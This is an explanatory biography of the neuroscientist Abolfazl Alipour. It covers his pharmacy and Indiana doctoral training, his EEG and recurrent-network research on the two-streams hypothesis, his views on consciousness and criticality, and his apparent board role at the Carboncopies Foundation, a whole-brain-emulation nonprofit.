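# Abolfazl Alipour: a professional biography

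## Who is Abolfazl Alipour, and what training and positions are on record?

Abolfazl Alipour is a neuroscience researcher who trained in pharmacy at Shiraz University of Medical Sciences in Iran, then became a doctoral student in psychology and neuroscience at Indiana University Bloomington. At Indiana, Alipour has used artificial neural networks to study vision and memory. In a profile for one of the university's laboratories, Alipour gives a professional goal of learning how to build sentient machines and transfer information from biological brains into them.

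A few terms come up often in connection with that plan. Phenomenal experience is what it feels like to see, hear or think something. The redness a person sees when looking at a tomato is part of phenomenal experience, while the wavelength of the light coming off the tomato is a physical fact. Neural coding is how the activity of nerve cells represents information. For example, some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that supports memory and navigation, fire mostly when the rat is in one spot, so a researcher who knows the code can estimate the rat's location from the firing alone.

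Neural recording means measuring the activity of nerve cells, either in a living brain or in tissue kept alive in a dish (in vitro). A recurrent neural network is a software network whose present state depends on its earlier states, which gives it a memory. If it receives a film of a turning cup frame by frame, its state at the tenth frame can still contain information about the first.

Whole brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the internal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. Alipour's wish to move information from brains into machines is close to this idea, although neither of Alipour's two laboratory profiles uses the term. The Carboncopies Foundation, a US nonprofit, promotes research towards such models, and its *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* lists research, education and outreach as its means. Volunteers run the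 foundation entirely, according to its *Meet Our Team*, which names the neuroscientist Randal Koene as co-founder and president and does not list Alipour. Even by the foundation's account, the field is at an early stage, and its *Carboncopies Research* describes the conversion of brain data into working emulations as "almost non-existent".

### The pharmacy doctorate

Alipour's first doctorate is in pharmacy, from Shiraz, but sources differ on its exact title. Alipour's profile at Indiana's Perception and Neuroimaging (PAN) Lab lists a "Pharmacy PhD, SUMS, Iran", while the entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics and their teachers, is headed *Abolfazl Alipour, Pharm.D*.

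These are different degrees. A Pharm.D. is a professional doctorate that prepares people to practise as pharmacists, mostly through courses and supervised practice. A PhD is a research degree earned with a dissertation. Alipour's degree is probably a Pharm.D., because in the text of the same PAN Lab profile Alipour writes of a "pharmacy doctorate", the ordinary English description of a Pharm.D. The "PhD" in the list of degrees looks like a loose label for it. If so, the doctorate Alipour began at Indiana would be a first research doctorate.

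Neither gives the year of the pharmacy degree. Neurotree gives no dates for Shiraz but lists Indiana from 2017, so Alipour had probably finished in Shiraz by then.

Alipour seems to have taken up brain research well before the move. Neurotree lists three earlier papers under the name, from 2013, 2016 and 2017, on a spelling device controlled by brain signals, the perception of motion, and decision making in a young chess player. These attributions could be wrong, because Neurotree matches papers to people by software and asks users to correct mistakes, and other researchers publish as "A. Alipour". But the subjects fit what Alipour says about earlier work. The PAN Lab profile lists psychophysics (measuring how perception changes as a stimulus changes), electrophysiology (measuring the electrical activity of nerve cells), animal behaviour and theoretical analysis as methods Alipour had tried.

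### Three laboratories at Indiana

Neurotree is the only source for the 2017 start date. The PAN Lab profile describes Alipour as a "double Ph.D. student in psychology and neuroscience". James, Alipour's supervisor there, confirms this in *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists Alipour among graduate students under "PBS / PNS", the abbreviations for Indiana's Department of Psychological and Brain Sciences and its Program in Neuroscience. James lists several earlier students under the same two programmes. An undated entry titled *Abolfazl Alipour* on Loop, a network for researchers run by the publisher Frontiers, gives Alipour's position as "Doctorate Student / Research Assistant".

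Alipour worked in or with three laboratories at Indiana, including the Newman Memory Lab. The lab's profile, *Abolfazl Alipour*, describes an interest in neural coding and information transfer in the hippocampus and connected structures, and a hope for what the research might explain. It mentions no particular experiment, so it is evidence of Alipour's membership and research topic but not of finished work.

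Thomas James, who has taught at Indiana since 2004, runs the PAN Lab and studies how people recognise objects, combine the senses and make decisions about what they perceive. Most of James's papers report brain imaging in human volunteers. Alipour describes a different job, building "novel hierarchical echo state networks" to predict signals that unfold over space and time. An echo state network is a recurrent neural network that takes little computation to train because its designer sets the internal connections once, usually at random, and training adjusts only the connections that produce the output. In a hierarchical version, several such networks are arranged in layers, with one feeding the next.

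Alipour based the design on two ideas from neuroscience. One is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on mainly the errors. The other is the canonical microcircuit, a small pattern of wiring that many neuroscientists believe repeats across the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

Alipour built the models in the PAN Lab and, according to the same profile, tested their predictions in a third laboratory, the Beggs Lab, with large-scale in vitro recording. John Beggs is an experimental neuroscientist who records from networks of neurons, according to *Beggs - Dahmen MiV Seminar*, a seminar notice from the Mind In Vitro research project at the University of Illinois. Sapien Labs' *Neuronal Avalanches* describes how, in early work, Beggs and the neuroscientist Dietmar Plenz took slices of cortex 0.3 millimetres thick from newborn rodents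 and grew them on a grid of electrodes, each 0.03 millimetres across. Such a grid records activity at dozens of points at once, so it can test a network model's predictions about how many cells behave together, which a single electrode could not do. Alipour's own recordings may have used different tissue and newer equipment.

The collaboration with Beggs is better documented than the recordings. In *A computational examination of the two-streams hypothesis*, Alipour, Beggs and colleagues (2021) used recurrent neural networks, including echo state networks, to compare how much memory two visual tasks need. The psychologist Joshua Brown is the third of the four authors and James is the last. So the three people whom the PAN Lab profile connects did publish together, but the study consists of computer simulations. The account of Alipour testing models against living tissue comes from the profile.

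### Dates and supervisors

Neither laboratory profile is dated, so the order of the laboratories is an inference. The strongest evidence is James's entry for Alipour, which begins in 2019. If Neurotree's 2017 date is right, Alipour had about two years at Indiana before the PAN Lab and could have spent them in the Newman Memory Lab.

The wording of the profiles supports the same conclusion. They share whole sentences, and the PAN Lab version looks like an expansion of the Newman version. It keeps the Newman version's two questions, about experience and about how neurons represent information, and adds two more, about the link between sensing and movement and about whether a single principle governs everything. Alipour also does not mention James or Beggs in the Newman profile, or the Newman lab in the PAN Lab profile.

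Alipour probably joined the Newman lab first and James's afterwards, and worked in the Beggs Lab in the same period as the work for James. The evidence does not prove this, because people shorten old biographies as well as lengthen them, and a student can belong to two laboratories at once. The subject matter does not help much either, because Alipour later went back to the hippocampus with different collaborators.

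James is the only person recorded as Alipour's supervisor, in the list of trainees. Neurotree, which records who trained whom, lists no supervisor for Alipour. Beggs provided a laboratory and co-wrote a paper with Alipour, and may well have had a formal role on a doctoral committee, but co-authorship does not establish one. The same is true of Brown and Zoran Tiganj, an Indiana researcher in psychology, neuroscience and computer science who is the corresponding author of a later paper with Alipour.

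### The PhD and the present post

The profiles, CV and papers that document Alipour's time at Indiana don't mention a completed PhD, a dissertation or a later employer. They also don't show that Alipour is still a student.

The Newman Memory Lab's website, for instance, still lists Alipour under "Graduate Students", above a 2026 copyright line. That line is part of the university's standard footer and doesn't indicate when Alipour wrote the text or when anyone last checked it. The Loop entry is no more reliable, since researchers often stop updating such entries when they move on.

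James's CV is more useful because its newest entries are from 2023. It lists Alipour's time in the laboratory as "2019-", with no end date, whereas for many former students James adds the year they left and the job they went to. This suggests that Alipour was still in the laboratory in 2023. However, the list may not be fully up to date, because another student's entry has been open since 2014, which would be a very long doctorate.

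The latest record of Alipour at Indiana is a research paper by Alipour, James and colleagues, *Self-supervised learning of scale-invariant neural representations of space and time*. It gives two affiliations for Alipour, the same Indiana psychology department and neuroscience programme as in James's list. The manuscript is undated, but the team ran its simulations in PyTorch 2.5.1, a version of the neural-network software library released in late October 2024. The team therefore ran them no earlier than that, some seven years after the start date in Neurotree.

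Alipour was therefore probably still connected with Indiana in late 2024, but the affiliation does not establish a job or status. Scientists normally list the institution where they did the work, even if they have left by the time a journal accepts the paper, and one of the other three authors may have run the final simulations. The affiliation would also be the same whether Alipour was still a doctoral student or had just graduated and stayed on.

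Other students' careers give a rough idea of how long Alipour's doctorate might take. Of those James lists under the same two programmes, one stayed for five years, another for eight, and a third for three years with a master's degree. Five to eight years would put the end of Alipour's doctorate between 2024 and 2027 if counted from 2019, or between 2022 and 2025 if counted from 2017. By the end of 2026, Alipour could plausibly have completed the PhD, still be working on it, or have given it up.

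A dissertation record in Indiana's repository or the thesis database ProQuest would confirm that Alipour finished the doctorate there. The title "Dr" isn't enough to confirm it, because Alipour already has a doctorate in pharmacy.

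## What has Alipour's research found?

Alipour's main published finding, made with Beggs, Brown and James, is that simulated neural networks needed a longer memory to recognise objects from different viewpoints than to judge orientation and size. This fits a well-known theory of how the brain divides up visual work, although one of the two types of network mostly did not show the effect. Alipour's earlier papers are about electrical signals recorded from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), and the latest paper is about a simulation of the hippocampus.

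### Early work on brain signals

Neurotree lists three early papers under "Alipour A", but only the chess study, *QEEG-based neural correlates of decision making* (Alipour, Seifzadeh and colleagues, 2017), is firmly attributable to Alipour. It gives Alipour's affiliations as Indiana's psychology department and a neuroscience laboratory at Shiraz University of Medical Sciences. This combination matches Alipour's career and shows a connection with Indiana by October 2017.

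The team wanted to know which parts of the brain are involved when a chess player makes a critical decision. Their only participant was a nationally recognized eight-year-old boy, who played against a computer for 15 minutes and lost. He said so aloud each time he began to think about an important move. The team compared these six episodes, which averaged 14 seconds each, with ten minutes in which he looked at a cross.

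During the decisions, slow theta waves were stronger in five of the 22 EEG channels, and faster beta waves were weaker over parts of the right hemisphere. Information also seemed to flow mostly from the back of the brain towards the front. Alipour and colleagues suggested that the boy's decisions were fairly automatic.

The evidence for this is weak, even for this one boy. Looking at a chessboard, speaking and moving a mouse all affect an EEG, so the differences from rest may have little to do with decisions. The study also had no novice for comparison, so it can't show what is special about a skilled player's brain.

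Some of the statistics also look wrong. For two of the five theta differences, the paper reports t values (a difference divided by its uncertainty) of about 2, with five degrees of freedom. It lists both as significant, but a standard two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t value of about 2.6.

The 2016 paper is probably also Alipour's, since it appeared in the same journal and concerns perception, one of Alipour's stated interests. It is about theta-gamma coupling, in which the strength of fast gamma waves rises and falls in step with slower theta waves. The task used ambiguous motion, which a viewer can see in either of two ways while the display stays the same. This lets researchers separate changes in perception from changes in what reaches the eye.

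The paper's title presents this coupling as a means of "neural communication", an idea that was still contested four years later. According to *Communication Through Coherence by Means of Cross-frequency Coupling* (2020), it remained unclear whether this kind of coupling directly relates to the synchronised rhythms that, in one theory, brain areas use to share information. So even a reliable link between coupling and perception wouldn't show that the coupling carries information.

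The 2013 speller paper is the least certain of the three attributions, because its topic is closer to medical engineering than to Alipour's later work and "A. Alipour" is a common byline. Spellers of this type show several fields that flicker at different rates. When the user looks at one, the visual cortex responds at the same rate, so a computer can identify the chosen field from the EEG.

The method can work well. *Non-invasive EEG-based BCI spellers from the beginning to today* reports 92% accuracy for a different speller, in which four flickering arrows move a cursor around a keyboard and a fifth field selects a letter.

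### The two-streams hypothesis

The simulation study, published online in August 2021 and in print in February 2022, tests part of the two-streams hypothesis, the idea that visual information travels through the brain along two main routes. The ventral stream runs from the back of the head down into the temporal lobe and mainly supports object recognition. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and mainly supports spatial judgement and action.

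*Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) describes evidence for such a division from the late 19th century, when researchers found that primates with parietal damage struggled to locate objects, while those with temporal damage struggled to tell them apart. In 1982 the neuroscientists Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin combined this and later evidence into a theory of two pathways, often called "what" and "where".

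Melvyn Goodale and David Milner then proposed a different division, based on what the brain does with the information. In their account, the ventral stream serves conscious perception and the dorsal stream guides movement. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, they also linked the ventral stream to long-term memory, which lets it work over longer periods and give meaning to what a person sees.

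Their theory implies that the dorsal stream needs little memory. To pick up a cup, a person needs to know its actual size and its position relative to the hand at that moment. If the person or the cup moves, the old measurements are useless. Recognising the cup, by contrast, is easier when the person can combine information from several glances.

Studies of brain damage support this. *Neural Dynamics of Visual Stream Interactions During Memory-Guided Actions* (Moraresku, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) reviews the case of D.F., a patient with ventral stream damage who had trouble grasping objects after a short delay. Some patients with parietal damage instead did better after a five-second delay than with none, perhaps because the ventral stream had stored the information they needed.

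Brain imaging also links the ventral stream to delayed action. In *Human fMRI Reveals That Delayed Action Re-Recruits Visual Perception*, an area involved in recognising objects became active again when people made a delayed movement, even though they could no longer see anything.

### Testing the memory claim with networks

Alipour and colleagues asked whether the tasks themselves require different amounts of memory, regardless of what system performs them. They trained identical recurrent neural networks, each on one of two tasks.

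In the object task, the network had to classify an object correctly from any viewpoint, which is a typical function of the ventral stream. In the other task, the network had to determine orientation and size, which researchers usually assign to the dorsal stream. A single view is enough to determine them accurately.

The team used two types of network. The first was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has a separate store of information, or cell state, for each unit. IBM's *What is long short-term memory (LSTM)?* gives the standard update rule:

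Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

Here Cₜ₋₁ is the old content of the store, and C̃ₜ is new content that the network might add. The forget gate fₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old content to keep. The input gate iₜ does the same for the new content. A third gate controls how much of the store affects the unit's output.

The network calculates each gate afresh at every step from the current input and its own previous output. The forget gate, for example, is

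fₜ = σ(W[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)

where xₜ is the input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights W and b. As a result, one unit can learn to keep a useful detail for a long time while its neighbour forgets almost everything at once.

The second type was a leaky-integrator echo state network. In a standard version, the state sₜ of the whole network changes according to

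sₜ = k × sₜ₋₁ + (1 − k) × tanh(W sₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

The memory coefficient k is the share of the old state that carries over directly to the next step. It is the same for every unit. W and V are the recurrent and input connections, which stay fixed during training.

A small change in k makes a large difference over time. Suppose a network is shown a film of a turning mug, and the handle disappears behind the mug ten frames before the end. If k is 0.9, and we ignore what the recurrent connections send back, the trace of the handle shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original strength. If k is 0.5, only about 0.1% remains.

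The two designs therefore offer different ways to estimate how much memory a task needs. A researcher can examine an LSTM's forget gates to see how long each unit has learned to retain information, or try different values of k in an echo state network to see which works best.

Alipour and colleagues found that the LSTM needed a longer memory for the object task than for the orientation and size task. To find out why, they compared objects whose parts could hide their other features, as a mug hides its own handle, with objects where this did not happen. The networks needed more memory when features could disappear from view.

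They also varied how the classes of objects were defined. Some classes contained only objects that looked alike, while others were looser and grouped objects with the same everyday name, such as a stool and an armchair as "chairs". The classes of similar-looking objects required more memory. The team's explanation is that memory lets a network fill in features between one viewpoint and the next, which probably works better when the objects in a class share the same features.

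Other research makes the result on hidden features more plausible. In *Beyond core object recognition*, brain recordings showed that people took longer to process partly hidden objects. A conventional network without recurrent connections matched people on fully visible objects but did much worse on partly hidden ones. However, people did this extra processing on a single image, so it is only loosely comparable to a memory that spans several views.

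The idea that memory helps with changes of viewpoint also has an older precedent. In *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes*, Rolls and Webb (2014) trained a model of the ventral stream with a learning rule that used a short trace of recent activity. Views that arrive close together in time usually belong to the same object, so the trace helps the model link them. The trained model recognised four objects from any view with about 90% accuracy. But in this model, memory shapes the connections during learning and may be unnecessary afterwards. A brain could likewise use memory to learn what a mug looks like from all sides and later recognise one at a glance.

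### Why the two networks disagreed

The echo state networks reproduced the LSTM result only under some conditions. Alipour and colleagues suggest that this type of network can't adjust its memory finely enough. It has a single coefficient, k, for all its units, and its recurrent connections don't change in training. If the object task requires a network to remember the handle and forget the lighting, a higher k would preserve both.

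This is a reasonable explanation. Jaeger, the computer scientist who devised echo state networks, makes the related point that all recurrent networks have some memory, but it is hard to train them to have a long one. LSTMs get around this with specially designed processing units.

However, the team's earlier results were different. In a 2020 preprint of the study, the echo state network showed the longer memory for objects, while the LSTM showed it only in larger datasets. In the published paper, these roles were almost reversed. The conclusion stayed much the same, although the echo state network no longer gave it the clearest support.

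A single memory coefficient can't be the whole reason for the later failure if a similar network succeeded before. The new tasks may also have exposed a weakness that the old ones did not. The preprint compared object recognition with orientation alone, whereas the published study added size and used different sets of objects and classes. Testing this explanation would require running both types of network on both versions of the tasks.

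The LSTM result still deserves more weight than the echo state result, because an LSTM can learn how much memory to use and the published study tested it under more conditions. But the finding applied to one type of network in one draft and a different type in another, so it probably depends a good deal on the details of the set-up.

### Does the result apply to brains?

Alipour and colleagues describe their findings as "consistent with" the two-streams theory, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The simulations suggest that a system which recognises objects from many angles would benefit from a longer memory, but they don't show that the ventral stream has one.

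Extra memory brought no benefit partly because the team picked an orientation and size task that a network can solve from the current view. The network also had to output only an answer, while the theory is about controlling movement, such as updating a reach as the hand approaches a cup.

It is unclear whether orientation belongs to the dorsal stream. Han and Sereno trained one network to identify objects and another to determine their orientation and location, then checked what other information each had kept. The identity network also contained spatial information, more about orientation than location, probably because orientation is useful for recognising objects. Recordings from animals and brain scans of humans also show information about shape in the dorsal stream and about space in the ventral stream.

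The strongest challenge to the idea that the dorsal stream retains information only briefly comes from studies of brain activity. Several imaging studies have found sustained parietal activity while people wait to make a movement. Moraresku and colleagues examined this more directly in nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. Each person saw two shapes, remembered which was closer to a central cross, waited about four seconds, and then moved a joystick to that shape's position.

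The electrodes covered both streams and the hippocampus. In the slow "alpha" band, 44 of 137 recording channels in the parietal region (32%) responded at some point in the task, compared with 64 of 169 in the ventral region (38%). These counts include responses while the shapes were still visible, so they don't measure memory alone. But example recordings from both regions also show marked changes in slow activity during the wait, when only a cross was visible. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the dorsal stream works only in real time.

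Moraresku's study doesn't directly contradict Alipour's simulations, because the two studies are about different kinds of memory. Moraresku's patients had to remember a position for a later movement, while Alipour's networks had to combine information to identify an object. The dorsal stream could be good at the first and have little need for the second. But the recordings do undermine the broader theory that the simulations were meant to support, that a short memory is a general feature of the dorsal stream.

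More recent network studies suggest that the brain might have two streams for reasons unrelated to memory. Han and Sereno found that networks with two separate pathways learned faster and more accurately than networks with one. This is probably because networks with two pathways have fewer connections to train. Two fully connected layers of 200 units each have 40,000 connections between them, but splitting each layer into two separate groups of 100 leaves only 20,000.

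Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026), in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, used a task closer to real action. They trained networks both to categorise about 450 three-dimensional objects and to identify where to grasp them. Networks whose pathways separated at a late stage learned the grasping task faster, with no loss in categorisation, because the two tasks interfered with each other less.

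Choi et al. also found in *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation* that what each branch of their network learned to do mattered most for how closely it resembled one of the brain's streams. These studies leave open whether the object task needs a longer memory, but they suggest that any difference in memory may result from what the streams are for, which is also how Alipour and colleagues framed their question.

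### The hierarchical networks and later work

Alipour's PAN Lab profile describes a more ambitious project that uses hierarchical echo state networks to predict signals. No published paper reports results from it. The two-streams study comes closest because it used echo state networks, but it compared the memory needs of two visual tasks and did not test a predictive model of the cortex. A 15-minute recorded talk online has the same title as the two-streams paper, and its listing doesn't name the speaker.

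The project is based on predictive coding, a theory in which higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors. If a person hears the same note several times and then a different one, the brain responds more strongly to the odd note. In the theory, this extra response is a prediction error. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) describes a 2012 proposal for how the canonical microcircuit could carry out predictive coding, with connections between particular layers of cells carrying predictions down and errors up.

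A hierarchy might also help with the problem Alipour's team later found in their echo state networks. If each level has its own memory coefficient, a lower level can follow rapid changes while a higher one tracks slower patterns. Jaeger had already proposed a stack of echo state networks in which higher layers extract slower, coarser features of a signal.

In *Network model of predictive coding based on reservoir computing*, Yonemura and Katori (2021) present a model close to the one Alipour describes. It is a hierarchy with separate areas for vision and hearing and a third that combines them. Each area uses a fixed recurrent network, as an echo state network does, to reproduce a changing sensory signal. So the general approach is workable, but we can't infer from this how well Alipour's version performed or whether it matched the recordings from living tissue.

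In a later paper, Alipour, James, Brown and Tiganj again studied memory that fades over time, now in the hippocampus. Some cells there fire at a particular moment after an event, and those that fire later do so for proportionally longer. The team found that a network could develop such cells by learning to reconstruct its own input, which came from units whose activity gradually decayed. When a simulated animal's speed controlled the rate of decay, the same network developed cells that responded to places instead of times.

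## What has Alipour said about conscious machines, and is there a documented role at Carboncopies?

Alipour believes that sentient machines are possible, and has suggested that experience is nothing more than the joining of information in the brain. A summary of a March 2019 workshop names an Abolfazl Alipour as a board member of the Carboncopies Foundation. This is very probably the same person, although the summary includes no biography to confirm it.

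### Two ideas about experience

Both Indiana profiles give the same reasoning for Alipour's goal of building sentient machines. Alipour argues that people who know how neurons produce phenomenal experience and represent information will be able to build artificial systems that can be sentient. Neither profile includes a design for such a machine or a test of whether it feels anything.

Alipour's ideas about what experience is appear only in the Newman Memory Lab profile. The first is that experience seems to be "nothing more than binding of representations", which Alipour equates with the transfer of coded information. A representation is a pattern of brain activity that stands for something, such as a colour. Binding joins separate representations, so when a red ball rolls past, a person sees a single ball even though partly different groups of cells respond to its colour, shape and movement.

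If that's right, sentient machines look feasible, because computers combine information all the time. But the claim may also imply that ordinary software has experiences. Warehouse software can link a parcel's colour, size and position, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. To avoid this, Alipour would need to specify which kinds of binding count, and the profile doesn't include that. Transfer and binding also differ, since a telephone line transfers coded speech without joining it to anything.

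Alipour presents the second idea more cautiously, as a hypothesis to investigate. The hypothesis, labelled "consciousness as a state of matter", is that consciousness happens when groups of neurons undergo a critical phase transition.

Alipour puts the label in quotation marks and names no author, but it is the title of a 2014 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark proposes that conscious matter differs from other matter in how it processes information, much as a liquid differs from a gas in how its molecules move. He looks for principles that would identify conscious matter in any quantum system, with or without neurons. The paper mentions links to critical phenomena in physics, but a phase transition in the brain is not its central claim. Alipour probably borrowed the phrase and combined it with a separate neuroscience theory about criticality.

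The PAN Lab profile, probably the later of the two, contains neither idea. This is a little surprising, because by then Alipour was working in the lab of Beggs, one of the best-known researchers on criticality. Alipour may have lost interest in the hypothesis, or may have wanted room to describe new work.

### Criticality and consciousness

A phase transition is a change in how the parts of a system behave together. Iron, for example, stops being a permanent magnet at about 770°C. This is a critical transition, meaning that a small disturbance at the transition point can spread through the whole system.

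The branching ratio, a common measure for networks of neurons, is the average number of cells that each active cell activates at the next step. If 100 cells are active and the ratio is 0.9, about 35 are active ten steps later (100 × 0.9¹⁰), and the activity soon dies out. With a ratio of 1.1, about 259 are active after ten steps, and the number keeps growing until the network runs out of cells to activate. At exactly 1.0, the critical point, the average stays at 100.

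In a critical network, most bursts of activity are small, but a few spread across the entire network. Beggs and Plenz reported this pattern in slices of rodent cortex in 2003, and Beggs has studied criticality ever since. Paul Middlebrooks, who hosts a podcast for The Transmitter (2025), explains that the theory appeals to researchers partly because networks transfer the most information at the critical point. Below that point, a signal fades before it gets far. Above it, almost any signal sets off the same widespread activity, so the activity doesn't show which signal caused it.

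Alipour doesn't connect these two ideas in the profile, but they may be related. If experience consists of binding information from different parts of the brain, it may need a network that lets information travel widely, and a critical network is good at that.

Some of the best evidence for a link between criticality and consciousness comes from anaesthesia. Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, studied healthy volunteers given propofol, xenon or ketamine. All of them stopped responding, but those on ketamine had vivid dreams, so they were still conscious. Brain activity moved away from criticality in the volunteers who lost consciousness. This suggests that criticality is related to experience, not only to the ability to respond.

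The team also used the EEG to predict how complex each volunteer's brain response to a magnetic pulse would be. Measuring that complexity is one of the most reliable tests of consciousness in people who can't communicate.

However, these results support a weaker claim than the one in Alipour's profile. They suggest that a conscious brain stays near a critical point, whereas Alipour's wording implies that consciousness occurs when neurons pass through a transition. If Beggs and Plenz were right about their slices, criticality also can't be enough for consciousness, because few people would think a slice of cortex in a dish is conscious. Researchers still disagree about whether healthy brains operate at a critical point.

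Even a perfect correlation would not solve what the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem, which is why any brain activity comes with experience. If people were conscious exactly when their branching ratio was close to 1, doctors would have an excellent test for patients under anaesthesia, but nobody would know why activity at that ratio feels like something.

Alipour's claim about binding allows one reply, which is that if experience is the binding of representations, there is no further fact to explain, just as nobody needs to explain why water always comes with H₂O. The usual objection is that the chemistry of H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, but a description of binding doesn't seem to explain why red looks the way it does.

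Koene has since developed a more detailed reply, which Carboncopies (2025) summarised in its December newsletter. Koene argues that people never have access to pure experience, only to reports of it, including those a brain makes to itself. A brain also models the world and the self within it, and relates everything else to that self. Any system organised this way would report a first-person point of view, much as a phone's map always shows the phone at the centre.

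This could explain why experience seems to belong to someone. But Koene doesn't claim that the model explains the character of particular sensations, such as the redness of red, which is a large part of what makes the problem hard. The fact that we learn about experience through reports also doesn't show that experience is only the process that produces them.

### What Carboncopies is trying to do

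Koene's reply matters to the foundation because it hopes doctors will one day use emulation to restore patients, and it wants to avoid creating a "philosophical zombie", which would behave exactly like the patient but feel nothing.

In late 2025 the foundation had nearly 100 team members, and its activities included workshops, university lectures and two journal clubs. One club discusses how to read memories from static brain data, such as a map of the connections between neurons. The other has studied work by Chalmers on the hard problem of consciousness and by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on how the brain models the self, according to Carboncopies' *Consciousness and Subjective Experience journal club*.

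According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, Koene has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from McGill University and taught at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain. He made the case for emulation at a January 2018 workshop, which Keith Wiley, a Carboncopies board member, summarised in *Transcending Biology* (Wiley, 2018).

Koene argues that a mind could run on different hardware that performed the same functions. He starts from the fact that people care about their thoughts and experiences and are unaware of the cells underneath. He compares the mind to a web browser, which can run on different kinds of computer because it depends on its code rather than on particular transistors.

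To get there, engineers would build a prosthesis for one brain region at a time. Each device would learn how its region turns inputs into outputs and then replace it, until no biological tissue remained. At the same workshop, Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California described an early example for the hippocampus. It records the firing of cells in an input area and an output area and learns how the two are related. It can then strengthen or replace that step in a damaged hippocampus, which helps the patient form new long-term memories.

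This is still very far from a whole brain. Koene acknowledged that recordings of activity may not be enough to build such devices, and that engineers may also need to know how the cells in a region connect. Koene and Wiley have also argued that people are mistaken to prefer gradual replacement to scanning a brain and building a copy.

The foundation's largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, addresses a more immediate problem. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of fruit fly brains, but Carboncopies points out that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. One reason is that researchers have no known correct answer to check a model against. If a model of a fly's brain behaves oddly, the error could be in the map, in the assumptions about how cells respond, or in the method used to build the model from them.

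The Challenge gets around this with artificial brains. The organisers generate a simulated network of neurons and train it to perform a secret function. They then produce the data that a laboratory would get from it, such as microscope images and electrical recordings, with realistic noise. Contestants try to rebuild the network from these data alone. The organisers score each attempt mainly on whether it performs the secret function, and also on how closely its activity and structure match the original.

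The foundation accepts that a method could work on an artificial brain and still fail on a real one. But a method that fails even when the answer is known probably isn't ready for a mouse brain. In December 2025 the foundation was still preparing to launch the Challenge.

### Alipour's role at the foundation

The evidence that Alipour served on the Carboncopies board comes from Wiley, a fellow board member. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of a workshop on 16 March 2019, lists "Carboncopies board members Mallory Tackett, Abolfazl Alipour and Keith Wiley" among the panellists. The panel also included Koene, then the foundation's chairman, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

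Wiley published the summary within a month of the event and would have known the other board members, so a mistake is unlikely. Wiley gives no affiliation for the panellist, so it is less certain that this is the Alipour who studied at Indiana. But the full name matches, and the Indiana student's interest in moving information from brains into machines would have been an obvious reason to join.

The workshop was about how emulation might affect the safety of advanced AI. Carboncopies' *AI Safety* lists the workshop's main questions, including whether an emulated brain could rapidly improve itself and whether emulation research might accelerate the development of dangerous AI. The panel took questions from the online audience and discussed interviews with Sandberg, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Wiley's summary shows that Alipour took part, but it doesn't attribute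 any particular remark or view to Alipour. The foundation's event page links to a transcript and a recording of more than five hours, which may include Alipour's remarks.

There is no record of when or how Alipour joined the board, or of when the appointment ended. Neither Alipour nor Tackett was on the foundation's team page in July 2026, so Alipour's absence is probably due to ordinary turnover.

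Alipour and Koene clearly had some contact through the board, but there is no sign that they did research together. For example, a 2025 conference poster about the Brain Emulation Challenge lists seven authors, and Alipour isn't one of them.

Another event that year was closer to Alipour's interests. In *Consciousness*, Carboncopies announced a workshop for 14 December 2019 on how to define and measure consciousness, and how an emulated brain could generate it. It listed the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Graziano among the contributors. It also planned a live panel but didn't name the panellists, so the announcement doesn't show whether Alipour was involved.

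### How the two agendas compare

Neither Alipour nor the foundation appears to have compared their aims in print, so any comparison is an interpretation of their separate statements. Both hope for artificial systems that have experiences, and both want to move something from a biological brain into a machine. Alipour's method of building a network model and testing its predictions against recordings from living tissue is also relevant to emulation, because anyone validating an emulation would have to do the same on a larger scale.

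One difference is how much researchers need to understand. Alipour wants the principles behind sentience, which an engineer could use to build a machine that resembles no particular person. An emulation might work without anyone knowing those principles, as long as it copied the right details. Koene and Sandberg concluded in their discussion that work on emulation wouldn't necessarily do much to advance AI. Wiley explains that emulation may depend less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on reproducing how individual neurons work. Alipour's project would be more likely to raise the concern about accelerating AI, because AI developers could use general principles of how brains process information.

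They may also differ about what a machine should receive from a brain. Alipour writes only of transferring information, which could mean anything from a single memory to a whole mind. Emulation is more demanding. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model contains information from that person's brain and might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The diary model could therefore count as a transfer of information in Alipour's sense without being an emulation.

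The phase-transition hypothesis could conflict with the foundation's approach. Koene holds that the right functional organisation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware. If consciousness depends on a pattern of activity, simulated neurons could presumably have it too. But if it is literally a state of matter, the transition might have to happen in the physical machine, and a computer chip doesn't go through one just because it simulates neurons that do. Alipour doesn't say which reading is right, but hopes to recreate the brain's mechanisms "in artificial substrates", which fits more easily with consciousness being a pattern of activity.
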